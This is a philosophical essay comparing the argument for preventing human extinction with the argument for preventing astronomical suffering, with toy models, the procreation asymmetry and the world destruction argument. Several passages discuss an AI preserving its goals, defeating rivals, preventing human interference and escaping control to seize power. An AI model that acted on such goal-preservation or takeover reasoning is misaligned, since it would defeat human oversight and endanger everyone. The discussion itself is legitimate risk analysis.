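| **Badness of suffering** | Must not outweigh the happiness in the future | Must be great enough to make prevention a top priority | Shared, but with different limits |

Neither argument depends on humanity settling space. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives is for Earth alone, and Baumann notes that an Earth-based future could also contain vast numbers of sentient beings. An early and unavoidable end to civilisation would undermine both arguments, because there would be few future lives to save and little future suffering to prevent.

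Both arguments rely on adding up value across lives, but in different ways. Bostrom allows that happy lives might add less value as the population grows, for instance if diversity matters. He thinks his conclusion survives as long as some significant component of value keeps adding up. But if the value of a happy population grew only with the logarithm of its size, 10¹⁶ happy people would be worth just 1.6 times as much as 10¹⁰, and the astronomical stakes would disappear. DiGiovanni cites work suggesting that many people do think happy lives add less value as the population grows, but think that one more miserable life is just as bad however many there are already. For people with this view, the adding up in the suffering argument is easier to accept than in the extinction argument.

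The premise that people can influence the far future is harder to establish for the suffering argument. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, distinguish two ways of doing so: reducing the risk of premature extinction, and influencing which other "persistent state" the world enters. DiGiovanni explains that a persistent state, once entered, lasts for a very long time, if not forever. Extinction is the clearest example because nobody is left to reverse it. People need to know what might kill everyone to reduce the risk of extinction, but to reduce future suffering they also need to know which kinds of surviving civilisation would be likely to cause it. DiGiovanni concedes that this may be very difficult. One response is to look for near-term events that could lock in a bad outcome, and another is to put later generations in a better position to act on what they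 learn.

Baumann raises an objection that applies to both arguments. In a very large future, a vast number of people will shape what happens, so any one person has little influence. Suppose that N people have an equal say over the welfare of N people. Each person's influence is then worth about one person's welfare, however large N is, so the astronomical stakes cancel out. The objection is weaker against the extinction argument, since people who never exist cannot correct the mistake that prevented them from existing. It is quite strong against the suffering argument, unless present decisions lock in what comes later or have some other unusual influence over it.

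AI is prominent in writing on suffering risk partly because it could make one set of goals last. DiGiovanni argues that an AI with goals of its own would try to preserve them, because it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had. If it also defeated its rivals and prevented human interference, its goals could shape the future for a very long time. The extinction argument doesn't depend on goals lasting in this way. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as machine intelligence among the sources of existential risk. But many longtermists now regard AI as the leading source this century, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out. So doubts about the danger from AI could weaken the practical case for the extinction argument too, even if its logic stays the same.

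If artificial minds turned out to be impossible, Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost to delay would fall from 10²⁹ per second to 10¹³, which is still enormous. The suffering argument would lose many of its scenarios, but industrialised animal exploitation and authoritarian control would remain, according to an essay by the Center for Reducing Suffering on why s-risks are not negligible. There may also be less agreement that happy machines are good than that miserable ones are bad. Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, remarks that many value systems give no positive value to computer programs in a state of bliss. He also suspects that people's views of what is bad overlap more than their views of what is good. If so, artificial sentience raises the stakes of the suffering argument more than those of the extinction argument.

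The arguments differ most clearly over the value of creating happy lives. Bostrom considers the case for preventing extinction without that premise, using a person-affecting version of utilitarianism that is concerned with people who exist now or will come to exist. If nobody alive in 2003 will live to use the resources of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life on average from each of the six billion people alive then, or 240 billion years in all. Bostrom puts this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction becomes a "very important but not completely dominating concern".

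Bostrom then partly restores the larger stakes by supposing at least a 1% chance that some people alive now will live long enough to benefit from a settled galaxy. But then speed matters as well as safety, since these people might die of old age first. The suffering argument doesn't need this assumption because it is concerned with the beings who will exist and suffer. It is compatible with the procreation asymmetry, the view that there is reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one.

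Both arguments assume that suffering is bad, but the extinction argument requires an upper limit on how much it counts, and the suffering argument requires a lower one. If suffering counts for too much, the future isn't worth saving and the extinction argument fails. If it counts for too little, preventing astronomical suffering may still be worthwhile without being a top priority. Both limits depend on how much happiness and suffering the future is likely to contain.

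### A simple model

Suppose that humanity's future exists with probability p and that, if it does, it contains happiness H and suffering S. Let w be the exchange rate, and let extinction have a value of zero. The expected value of the future is

V = p(H − wS).

If a project raises the probability of survival from p to p + d, the expected value rises by

d(H − wS).

If a project instead reduces suffering by a fraction e, from S to (1 − e)S, the expected value rises by

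p × e × w × S.

The probability p appears here because less suffering in the future makes a difference only if there is a future.

To compare the two projects, suppose H = 100 and S = 10 as before, with p = 0.8 and d = e = 0.01. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The survival project raises the chance that humanity survives from 80% to 81%, while the suffering project removes 1% of future suffering.

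| Exchange rate w | Value of the future if it exists | Value of the survival project | Value of the suffering project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 5.6 | 44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | −100 | −1 | 1.6 |

At an exchange rate of 1, the survival project is worth about eleven times as much as the suffering project. The two projects are worth the same at a rate of about 5.6. At 10, the survival project is worth nothing, and at 20 it does harm because it makes a future with negative value more likely.

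The value of the survival project, d(H − wS), is positive only if the future itself is worth having, which again requires that

H/S > w.

Althaus and Gloor state this condition in words. They compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery over possible futures, where a few futures are wonderful and others contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. The more someone cares about suffering relative to happiness, the less attractive the tickets are. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that reducing s-risks raises the average value of a ticket whether or not one wants to buy more. In the model, this is because the suffering project has positive value at any exchange rate above zero.

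Althaus (2018) names the two sides of the condition. The "E-ratio" is the ratio of good to bad that a person expects in the future, and the "N-ratio" is the person's exchange rate between the two. The more the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the stronger the case for reducing extinction risk. To measure the N-ratio, he proposes asking people to imagine a new world in which X people live in a utopia and 100 people suffer extremely, and to give the smallest X for which they would want to create it. Someone who answers 100,000 has an N-ratio of about 1,000 for these particular kinds of good and bad, if each happy life counts as one unit of good and each miserable life as one unit of bad.

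The condition shows only whether reducing extinction risk is good, not whether something else would be better. With the numbers above, the future is worth having at any exchange rate below 10, but the suffering project is the better choice at any rate above 5.6. At a rate of 6, for example, the future is worth +40, the survival project 0.4, and the suffering project 0.48. So a person can prioritize suffering risk while believing that the future will be good on balance. Baumann (2017) makes the same point without a model, saying that work on s-risks doesn't require a particularly pessimistic view of humanity's future.

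### Limits of the model

The value of 5.6 depends on the assumption that the two projects are equally tractable, in the sense that d = e. In general, they are worth the same when

w = (H/S) × d / (d + pe).

If the same effort could reduce suffering by 10% instead of 1%, this threshold would fall to about 1.1, so even someone who weighed happiness and suffering almost equally would choose the suffering project. If it could reduce suffering by only 0.1%, the threshold would rise to about 9.3. Baumann warns that asking how much happiness and suffering the future contains can make extinction risk reduction look like the default choice. The more relevant comparison is between how much suffering people can prevent and how much happiness they can create with additional resources.

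The meaning of equal tractability is also unclear here. Raising the probability of survival from 80% to 81% lowers the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%, a reduction of a twentieth, while the suffering project removes only a hundredth of the suffering. If each project removed a hundredth of its own problem, d would be 0.002, and the two would be worth the same at an exchange rate of 2. No known fact makes either comparison the right one, so the model cannot show which project is better without evidence about what each would cost.

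A single average for suffering also hides how the suffering is distributed across possible outcomes. An expected value of S = 10 could describe a future that is certain to contain 10 units of suffering, or one with a 1% chance of 1,000 units and a 99% chance of none. The model treats these futures alike, but a focus on worst outcomes makes sense only for the second. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) instead represents the value of the future as a probability distribution and links different features of its shape to different priorities.

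The exchange rate may not be a single number either. Althaus gives the example of Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one hour of it. She therefore has at least two very different exchange rates. Althaus also doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units, so a rate of 10 means little until someone specifies which experiences it compares.

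The model also assumes that extinction leaves nothing of value or disvalue behind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, likewise describes extinction as eliminating experience entirely. This may be right for an asteroid, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to create suffering minds of its own. If X is the suffering that would follow extinction, raising the probability of survival by d is worth

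d(H − wS + wX).

If X = 5, the survival project is good at any exchange rate below 20, twice the previous limit. If X is 10 or more, it is good at every exchange rate, since extinction would then bring at least as much suffering as survival and none of the happiness. Althaus and Gloor note that a morally indifferent AI might also create happy minds, which would make the survival project less valuable. In this model, for someone with an exchange rate of 15, reducing the risk from an asteroid by one point has a value of −0.5, while the same reduction in the risk from an AI that would leave 5 units of suffering behind has a value of +0.25.

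## Can each argument stand where the other fails?

Two arguments are logically independent if someone can consistently accept either one while rejecting the other. The extinction argument and the suffering argument could be independent even though they share most of their premises, since someone can reject one argument and keep the other by disputing a single premise that only one of them uses. The obvious way to check is to take moral views that people actually hold and work out which of the two arguments each view supports.

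### The procreation asymmetry

If a couple know that any child of theirs would live in constant pain and die young, most people would say that they have a strong reason not to have the child. If the child would be happy instead, far fewer people would say that its happiness gives the couple a reason to have it. Together, these two judgements are called the procreation asymmetry. According to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, the philosopher Jan Narveson was the first to formulate it, in 1967. Jeff McMahan took it up in 1981.

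Extinction would kill about eight billion people, which is as terrible for someone who accepts the asymmetry as for anyone else. It would also prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives, on Bostrom's estimate for Earth alone. According to the asymmetry, we have a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy people just because they would be happy. The absence of the happy lives is therefore no reason to prevent extinction, and the absence of the miserable ones counts, if anything, in its favour. This reduces the number of lives that count against extinction from at least 10¹⁶ to about 8 × 10⁹, less than a millionth as many.

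The asymmetry does not affect the suffering argument, which does not depend on the value of creating happy lives. If 10¹³ of the 10¹⁶ lives would be miserable, someone who accepts the asymmetry still has a reason to prevent each of those 10¹³.

In this respect the suffering argument rests on the less disputed premise. Total utilitarians and defenders of the asymmetry disagree about whether there is a reason to create happy people, but agree that there is a reason not to create miserable ones. "Narrow" person-affecting views are an exception. Greaves and MacAskill point out that these views make any two outcomes with different populations incomparable, so a miserable future would be no worse than an empty one, and they find the views implausible for that reason.

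The asymmetry also applies to whole lives. Someone who endures a week of torture and then lives happily for eighty years may well have a life worth living, in which case the asymmetry gives no reason against creating him. So it supports the suffering argument most directly when the suffering occurs in lives that are miserable overall.

Philosophers have found the asymmetry plausible but hard to explain. One explanation, that adding a happy person is exactly as good as adding nobody, has an absurd implication. If it is true of a person with a welfare of 5 and also of a person with a welfare of 10, then a life at 5 is as good as a life at 10.

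The philosopher Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing having children with making promises. He defends this explanation in his dissertation, *Making people happy, not making happy people* (2014), and in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). A person who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them. Someone who never promises anything still complies with the rule "if you make a promise, keep it". On Frick's account, reasons to give people well-being are also conditional, because they apply only if those people exist. Parents therefore comply if they have a happy child or no child, but not if they have a miserable one.

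Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise this account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones. *Against conditional beneficence*, an EA Forum essay, is less favourable. It grants that many regard Frick's paper as the best existing defence, but argues that he treats two distinctions as one when he separates reasons about states of affairs from reasons about the individuals in them.

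Uncertainty is a further problem for the asymmetry, because every child has some chance of a miserable life. If that chance counts against having the child, and the much larger chance of a happy life doesn't count in favor, it seems that nobody should ever have children. Few defenders of the asymmetry believe this. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) looks for a complete theory that includes the asymmetry and treats uncertainty plausibly. He proposes principles that reduce choices under uncertainty to choices without it, and choices affecting many people to choices affecting one. He then asks what the resulting views imply about extinction risk.

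If all these defences of the asymmetry fail and there is a reason to create happy people, the extinction argument has the premise it lacked. The suffering argument is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the asymmetry.

### What the asymmetry leaves of longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the longtermist case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population. On a person-affecting approach, extinction is in itself neutral at worst, since it leaves nobody in existence who is worse off.

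Greaves and MacAskill think longtermism still holds, because people can also influence which persistent state a surviving civilisation enters. Their example is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually everything. Such an AI might seize power, or an authoritarian leader might use it to crush all opposition and then hand control to an AI successor with the same ideology. Either regime could rule over a very large population, so the choice is between better and worse futures with populations of roughly the same size, and most views about population favour the better one. They add that their argument holds even if humanity's future would be bad on balance, since work on AI could make it less bad.

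Different decisions about AI would in time produce entirely different populations. The people in the better future would not have existed in the worse one, so in a sense nobody is better off. Philosophers call this difficulty the non-identity problem. In *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Southan (2022) summarizes Mogensen's paper on the problem's consequences for longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill appeal to "wide" person-affecting views, which match each member of the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare their welfare, even though they are different people. Frick also wants his theory to accommodate the problem.

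Suppose AI could lead to any of three futures with 10¹⁶ people each: one where everyone is blissful, one where everyone is moderately happy and one where everyone is miserable. A wide view gives us reason to prefer the blissful future to the moderately happy one, and to avoid the miserable one. Someone who accepts the asymmetry but rejects comparisons between different people has only the reason to avoid misery, so the suffering argument is more or less all that remains of longtermism for that person.

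Rejecting longtermism altogether on moral grounds seems difficult. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson considers people who would reject it even if they had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. His series of impossibility results shows that this position has severe theoretical drawbacks. He suspects that these are worse than the drawbacks of accepting longtermism, and that critics would do better to dispute the facts.

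### People now alive

Someone can also oppose extinction without caring about the far future. A woman who wants her children to grow old and values the music and science that people have built over centuries has an excellent reason to want humanity to survive, even if she doubts that a computer could ever feel anything. Her reason does not depend on how many people might live later or on whether creating them would be good.

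She might not share Parfit's view that a war that kills everyone is very much worse than one that kills 99% of people. If only the deaths matter, the first war is worse only by the last 80 million deaths. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025) similarly thinks people should treat extinction by mass death roughly like any other mass death, with ten billion deaths worse than ten million because there are more of them. But her attachment to human projects gives her some further reason to think extinction is worse, because survivors could carry on a language or a science.

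How much priority she should give to extinction depends on the size of the risk and the cost of reducing it. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that mosquito nets save one life per $4,000. They suppose, as a highly conservative guess, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove 1% of that risk. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, this spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is about a third as cost-effective as nets. If the risk is instead 5%, the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that they cite, the cost is $250 per life.

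Their estimate for pandemics is very different. Spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce a 1-in-22,000 risk of extinction by 1%, saving about 3,600 lives in expectation at nearly $70 million each. This leaves out the smaller pandemics that the same spending would prevent. So someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably make preventing extinction from AI a top priority, but not preventing extinction from pandemics. However, the AI figures are very uncertain, and Greaves and MacAskill say no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind.

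The same woman has much less reason to fear astronomical suffering. In the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use, a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could contain 10⁴⁵ lives if digital minds are possible and 10³⁶ if they are not. If she is right about computers, the number of possible victims falls by a factor of a billion. Space settlement also becomes less likely, because digital beings would be easier to sustain on very long journeys. But 10³⁶ is still enormous, so to dismiss the risk she must also believe that biological settlement is unlikely, that settlers would treat people and animals decently, or that the distant future is not her concern.

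She does not accept the extinction argument itself, which is about losing a vast good future, but her example shows that opposition to extinction doesn't depend on the suffering argument. A total utilitarian who shares her doubts about computers, and expects biological beings to live well, could accept the extinction argument and still think astronomical suffering too unlikely to be a priority. This position is consistent, but it depends on confident predictions about the future, whereas a defender of the asymmetry can separate the two arguments on moral grounds alone.

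### Knutsson's ethics of risk

Both arguments, as set out so far, rely on the principle that people should maximise expected value. Knutsson, who works at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, starts from the ethics of risk, the branch of philosophy concerned with when people may expose others to danger. He does not assume expected value maximisation or any other general moral theory.

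Knutsson thinks that imposing a risk always needs justification, and that it is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the people at risk have not consented, or if someone else makes the decision or gets the benefit. It is especially bad if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it does not reduce anything bad. He gives the example of a driver who slightly endangers pedestrians by speeding to hospital with an injured passenger. This seems right if it may save the passenger from chronic pain, but it would be indefensible if the only purpose were to make someone's pleasure more intense.

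He argues that settling space on a large scale to create happy lives has all the bad features at once. Future people cannot consent, and some may suffer more intensely than anyone can today. The victims would never have had a chance of the benefits, because the happy people of a good future and the miserable people of a bad one are different individuals. He thinks that appealing to something grander than individual welfare, such as the flourishing of civilisation, does not help, and he compares it to accepting the misery of innocent people for the sake of national glory.

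Knutsson regards the deaths in an extinction as a serious matter, but he doubts that the absence of future happiness would be a disaster, any more than a lifeless planet is. He also sees something selfish in a generation that secures its own survival in a way that puts later generations in greater danger. He concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least do not increase it.

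Many measures would pass. Knutsson recommends preventing the most dangerous conflicts, improving moral character (especially compassion, caution and contentment), and building AI safety mechanisms that guard against astronomical suffering as well as extinction. He also suggests helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that strengthen their defences. This relieves suffering now and may discourage future aggressors.

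The argument is more convincing about filling space with new people than about preventing extinction. A doctor who saves a child makes it possible for the child's descendants to suffer, but few people would accuse her of imposing a risk on them. Knutsson mentions that saving lives enables later harm but does not show that this resembles careless driving. He also doubts that positive value exists. He says his analysis does not merely apply this doubt, but someone who thinks a flourishing future is worth great risks will probably reject the comparison between future happiness and a driver's passing pleasure.

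Even so, a person can follow this reasoning without adding up welfare across trillions of lives or multiplying it by small probabilities. They can therefore be concerned about astronomical suffering without accepting some of the premises that the suffering argument shares with the extinction argument. But the conclusion is weaker, because Knutsson's analysis mainly limits how people may pursue survival and does not by itself make astronomical suffering a top priority.

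### The world destruction argument

If suffering counts and the happiness of unborn people does not, an empty world seems to be the best one possible, because it contains no suffering and its lack of happy people is no loss. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) traces this objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view that no good can counterbalance certain evils. In 1958, R. N. Smart published an English version directed at negative utilitarianism, which in its strong form requires people only to minimise suffering. The theory would apparently oblige anyone who could painlessly kill everyone to do so.

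Many people who accept the suffering argument can ignore the objection. Someone who expects the future to be good on balance and wants to prevent its worst parts has no reason to prefer an empty world. The asymmetry alone does not imply that an empty world is best either. Perhaps happy lives can make up for miserable ones in the same population, even if their happiness gives nobody a reason to create them.

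The simplest version of this solution gives a population with happiness H and suffering S the value min(0, H − S), so happiness can cancel suffering but never raise the total above zero. If H = 100 and S = 10, the value is zero, and an empty world is no better. But the value is still zero if S falls to 0, so this version gives no reason to prevent the suffering. A defender of the suffering argument would therefore need a more complicated theory.

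Knutsson answers the world destruction argument against negative utilitarianism by raising a similar objection to traditional utilitarianism, which many of the argument's proponents favour. Suppose everyone lives in a paradise with no suffering and a total welfare of 100. Someone could painlessly kill them all and replace them with new beings whose total welfare is 101. Traditional utilitarianism implies that she should. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, because people already approve of the latter in some cases, such as putting down a badly injured animal. He concludes that the world destruction argument is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism.

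That is a fair reply to a utilitarian, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong whatever the result and rejects both theories. The two theories also differ in an awkward case that Knutsson himself lists. Only negative utilitarianism would approve of destroying, without replacing, a paradise whose one flaw is some mild and brief suffering. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson grants that the common objections do little to decide between the theories, but offers new counterexamples that he thinks apply only to negative utilitarianism. *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that traditional utilitarianism faces similar and worse ones.

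Another answer is that trying to end the world would be a bad way to reduce suffering. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them, and new sentient species could evolve. Knutsson adds that AI is one of the more feasible causes of human extinction and might create far more sentient beings than it killed. There are also strong practical reasons to compromise with the many people who want humanity to survive. He acknowledges opposing considerations, including that extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering through space.

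Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, make a related case against the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a sufficiently risk-averse person might have to favour hastening extinction to rule out a long and miserable future. They answer that it may be more effective to work directly against whatever would make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. Universal voluntary childlessness is very unlikely, so hastening extinction would in practice mean war or something similar, which could make a miserable future more likely. They also argue that, for the same reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to replace a miserable future with a happy one than with extinction. A strict negative utilitarian would not accept this last point, because happiness has no value on that view.

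One of their examples gives even a negative utilitarian a reason to keep humanity going. Suppose each civilisation has a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia, and a civilisation will arise on a nearby planet unless humans prevent it. If humanity dies out now, the chance of a dystopia there is 30%. If humanity survives and has a 50% chance of developing the means to intervene, the chance of a dystopia there falls to 15%. The example makes the large assumption that humanity's survival in the meantime creates no new suffering on Earth.

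All these practical replies depend on facts that could change. If there were a reliable and painless way to end all sentient life, and nothing worse would follow, negative utilitarianism would still recommend using it. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that people produce better results by acquiring firm moral dispositions, such as a refusal to kill, than by calculating in each case. But Knutsson points out that on Hare's theory the act would still be right if it had the best results, even for someone whose character prevented her from doing it. He also thinks a utilitarian might be expected to calculate when the stakes are this high.

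A defender of the asymmetry can more easily adopt a separate rule against killing, since the asymmetry is about whom to create. The rule would forbid murdering eight billion people even to prevent 10¹³ miserable lives. But anyone who adopts the rule gives up maximising expected value in at least one case, and has to explain why the suffering argument may still rely on maximising in others. The rule also does not count against a painless extinction in which everyone freely decides not to have children. A defender of the asymmetry may have to accept that the only thing wrong with such an extinction would be its effects on the last generation.

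Another option is to change the theory of value. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces the aim of minimising suffering with a theory based on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. This requires a separate argument that needs are what matter, and someone who began from the badness of suffering may not accept it.

Knutsson accepts that an empty world would lack nothing of value, because he believes that positive well-being does not exist. He reports that even his greatest accomplishments have mainly brought relief, sometimes with excitement about what to do next, and never a feeling he would call better than neutral. His view removes the puzzle of why suffering should count when happiness does not. But it requires people who think they have been happy to accept that their best experiences were merely free of anything bad. Knutsson admits he is unsure what more he could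 say to someone who disagrees.

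## Does accepting the extinction argument commit one to the suffering argument?

Anyone who fears that AI could wipe out humanity already accepts most of the premises for fearing that it could cause astronomical suffering. Dismissing the second danger requires a further belief, such as that software cannot suffer or that good values will govern the future. So people who accept the extinction argument because of AI have a reason to take suffering risk seriously, but they are not committed to putting it first. Whether they should depends largely on how probable astronomical suffering is, and published work gives only a very rough idea of that. The reasoning below doesn't apply to someone worried only about asteroids, who has assumed nothing about powerful AI.

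### Daniel's case

The best argument that accepting the extinction argument commits one to the suffering argument is in Daniel's 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk. He says that worrying about s-risks requires considering only technologies that people who work on AI risk already consider. The two that matter most are artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, which could make space settlement possible. He infers that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. At the very least, he says, the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

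A natural objection is that a universe full of suffering is such a specific outcome that it is unlikely unless someone wants it. Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to cause suffering, but he thinks such an AI is only a tiny part of the danger. Suffering could happen by accident, if the first sentient machines had no language and nobody noticed that they were in pain. It could also be useful to an AI that is indifferent to it, such as a paperclip maximiser whose worker programs rely on something like pain.

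The last route Daniel describes is conflict, which he illustrates with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants Greta, an uploaded human mind, to run a smart home. When she refuses, he speeds up her time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He only wants her to obey and doesn't value her suffering for its own sake.

Some expert opinion supports the accidental route. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other specialists about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked what share of the digital minds existing ten years after the first one would have been created by humans on purpose. The median answer was 37%, but large groups answered close to zero and close to 100%. Respondents also broadly expected the public to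 underestimate these minds' capacity for welfare.

However, two outcomes can depend on the same technology without being equally likely. Before a paperclip maximiser can fill galaxies with suffering workers, it has to escape human control, which is most of what extinction by AI requires. It then also has to build sentient minds in enormous numbers, and they have to suffer, so an s-risk of this kind must be less likely than an AI takeover. But a thriving human civilisation could build voiceless machines that suffer without any takeover, which adds to the total probability of s-risks. S-risks could therefore be either less or more likely than extinction, and we can't tell which from the list of technologies.

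DiGiovanni, writing for the same organisation six years later, thinks the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. Daniel is talking about s-risks in general, so the two may disagree less than it appears. But DiGiovanni also gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to pursue goals other than suffering. None of Daniel's routes requires an agent that values suffering for its own sake, which answers the second reason but not the first.

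Daniel also warns against trusting the feeling that s-risks are absurd. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an example of something that has never happened. This is a good reason to give the feeling little weight, but it is not evidence that s-risks are likely, because most unprecedented things people can imagine never happen.

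The remaining burden of proof is that someone who believes superintelligent AI may soon exist, escape control and spread through space should be able to explain why none of this would involve suffering minds. There are reasonable explanations, but most are weaker than they look.

### From a serious risk to the first priority

Even someone with no such explanation doesn't have to put suffering risk first. Daniel himself calls it a "flawed argument" to conclude that the worst risks are the top priority just because they are the worst, though he doesn't claim that anyone has argued this. He says that on nearly any set of values, there would be no point in working on an s-risk that had zero probability or that nobody could do anything about.

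A short calculation shows how much the probability matters. Let the good future that extinction would destroy be worth 1, and let the future that an s-risk would produce be worth −k. The s-risk then costs 1 + k, because a good future is lost and a bad one takes its place. If the s-risk is q times as likely as extinction, and the same effort removes the same fraction of either risk, the two deserve equal priority when

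q(1 + k) = 1.

| Likelihood of the s-risk compared with extinction | How bad its outcome must be for equal priority (k) |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 1 |
| A tenth as likely | 9 |
| A hundredth as likely | 99 |
| A thousandth as likely | 999 |

Suppose Daniel is right that s-risks are about half as likely as extinction by AI. Then even a classical utilitarian should give the two roughly equal priority, provided she thinks the bad future would be as bad as the good one would be good. If s-risks are a hundredth as likely, she should prioritize preventing extinction, while someone who gives suffering about a hundred times the weight of happiness would still be undecided between the two. DiGiovanni likewise says that if the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, reducing them is worth less to people who expect the future to be very good.

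The table overstates the loss from some s-risks because it assumes that an s-risk makes the future bad overall. Some s-risks would leave the future good on balance, and these would be a smaller loss than extinction.

### Reasons to accept one argument and decline the other

Someone might accept the extinction argument but reject the suffering argument because they doubt that machines can suffer. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will eventually create them. Only 12% of respondents put the probability of their creation below 50%. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably overrepresented people who find digital minds likely or important, since they recruited partly through groups that study the subject, so an outsider can reasonably be more sceptical. But lowering the probability of their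 creation from 73% to 10% makes one's estimate of the s-risks that depend on digital minds only about seven times lower, which may not be enough to dismiss them.

Bostrom's largest estimates of the loss from extinction consist almost entirely of digital lives. Someone who counts these lives when they are happy also can't consistently ignore digital suffering on the grounds that it is digital. They could still distinguish between kinds of software. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought simulated brains were the most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be systems based on machine learning. A person might therefore expect that emulated people will be created with care and be happy, but doubt that a paperclip maximiser's worker programs would feel anything. This view is coherent, though it doesn't rule out that emulated people like Greta would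 be mistreated.

Another reason is confidence that good values will prevail. Most people want more happiness and less suffering, so a civilisation able to abolish suffering might well do so. DiGiovanni cites some encouraging trends, including better health, greater life satisfaction and moral concern for a widening range of beings. But Althaus and Gloor argue in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that good values are not enough, and that technology has so far made things worse for farmed animals. Hardly anyone wanted these animals to suffer, but by DiGiovanni's figures, people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

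This confidence is also hard to reconcile with fear of AI. People who think AI may cause extinction usually think so because they doubt that human values will control it, so they can't rely on human values to prevent suffering in the futures where AI takes over. They would need the separate claim that an AI with alien goals would create few suffering minds, which is difficult to support.

Some people avoid the problem by assuming that there are only two possible outcomes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes and rejects a common view that the results of superintelligent AI are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. This view leaves little room for a future in which people solve alignment and vast numbers of beings suffer anyway. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives another reason to doubt it.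 It puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. A future can fall that far short without containing any misery, so this is not an estimate of suffering, but it does suggest that survival doesn't guarantee good values.

Althaus and Gloor report hearing from some prominent effective altruists who expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor find this much too confident, because there are so many unknown ways to be wrong. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure of a future with a million units of happiness and one unit of suffering, but allows a 0.1% chance of a million units of each. The expected suffering is then about 1,001 units (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000), nearly all of it from the 0.1% chance, and the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering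 falls from a million to about a thousand. This person can still be an optimist, and Althaus and Gloor themselves expect more happiness than suffering, plausibly quite a bit more, if the two count equally.

Low tractability is probably the best of these reasons, because someone can accept every claim about the danger and still not know what to do about it. In Sentientism's *S-Risks with Tobias Baumann*, an interview about his book, Baumann calls what to do the "million-dollar question". He suggests that the answer is perhaps more research, so that later generations will be better placed to act, and acknowledges that people may find this unsatisfactory. DiGiovanni adds that unpredictable events could stop or reverse any small improvement that people hope will grow over time.

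There are also reasons to think that work on s-risks could be effective. Althaus and Gloor compare creating a wonderful future to hitting a bull's-eye, and think avoiding terrible ones could be easier. DiGiovanni suggests that preventing s-risks from AI may require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI, whereas bringing the risk of misalignment close to zero may be very hard. Few people have worked on s-risks, so easy ways to reduce them may remain. These are plausible conjectures, but nobody has shown how much any project reduces the probability of astronomical suffering. Someone who accepts the extinction argument can reasonably wait for better evidence before moving money or time to s-risks, so long as they don't treat the lack of a plan as proof that there is no danger.

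### How the probabilities combine

Someone might also reject the suffering argument because they think astronomical suffering is too unlikely. Althaus and Gloor's main reply is their disjunctive argument that the probabilities of many unlikely routes can add up. With ten independent routes at 1% each, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Althaus and Gloor cite Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) on the "disjunction fallacy". People underestimate such totals and sometimes even judge "A or B" to be less likely than A alone.

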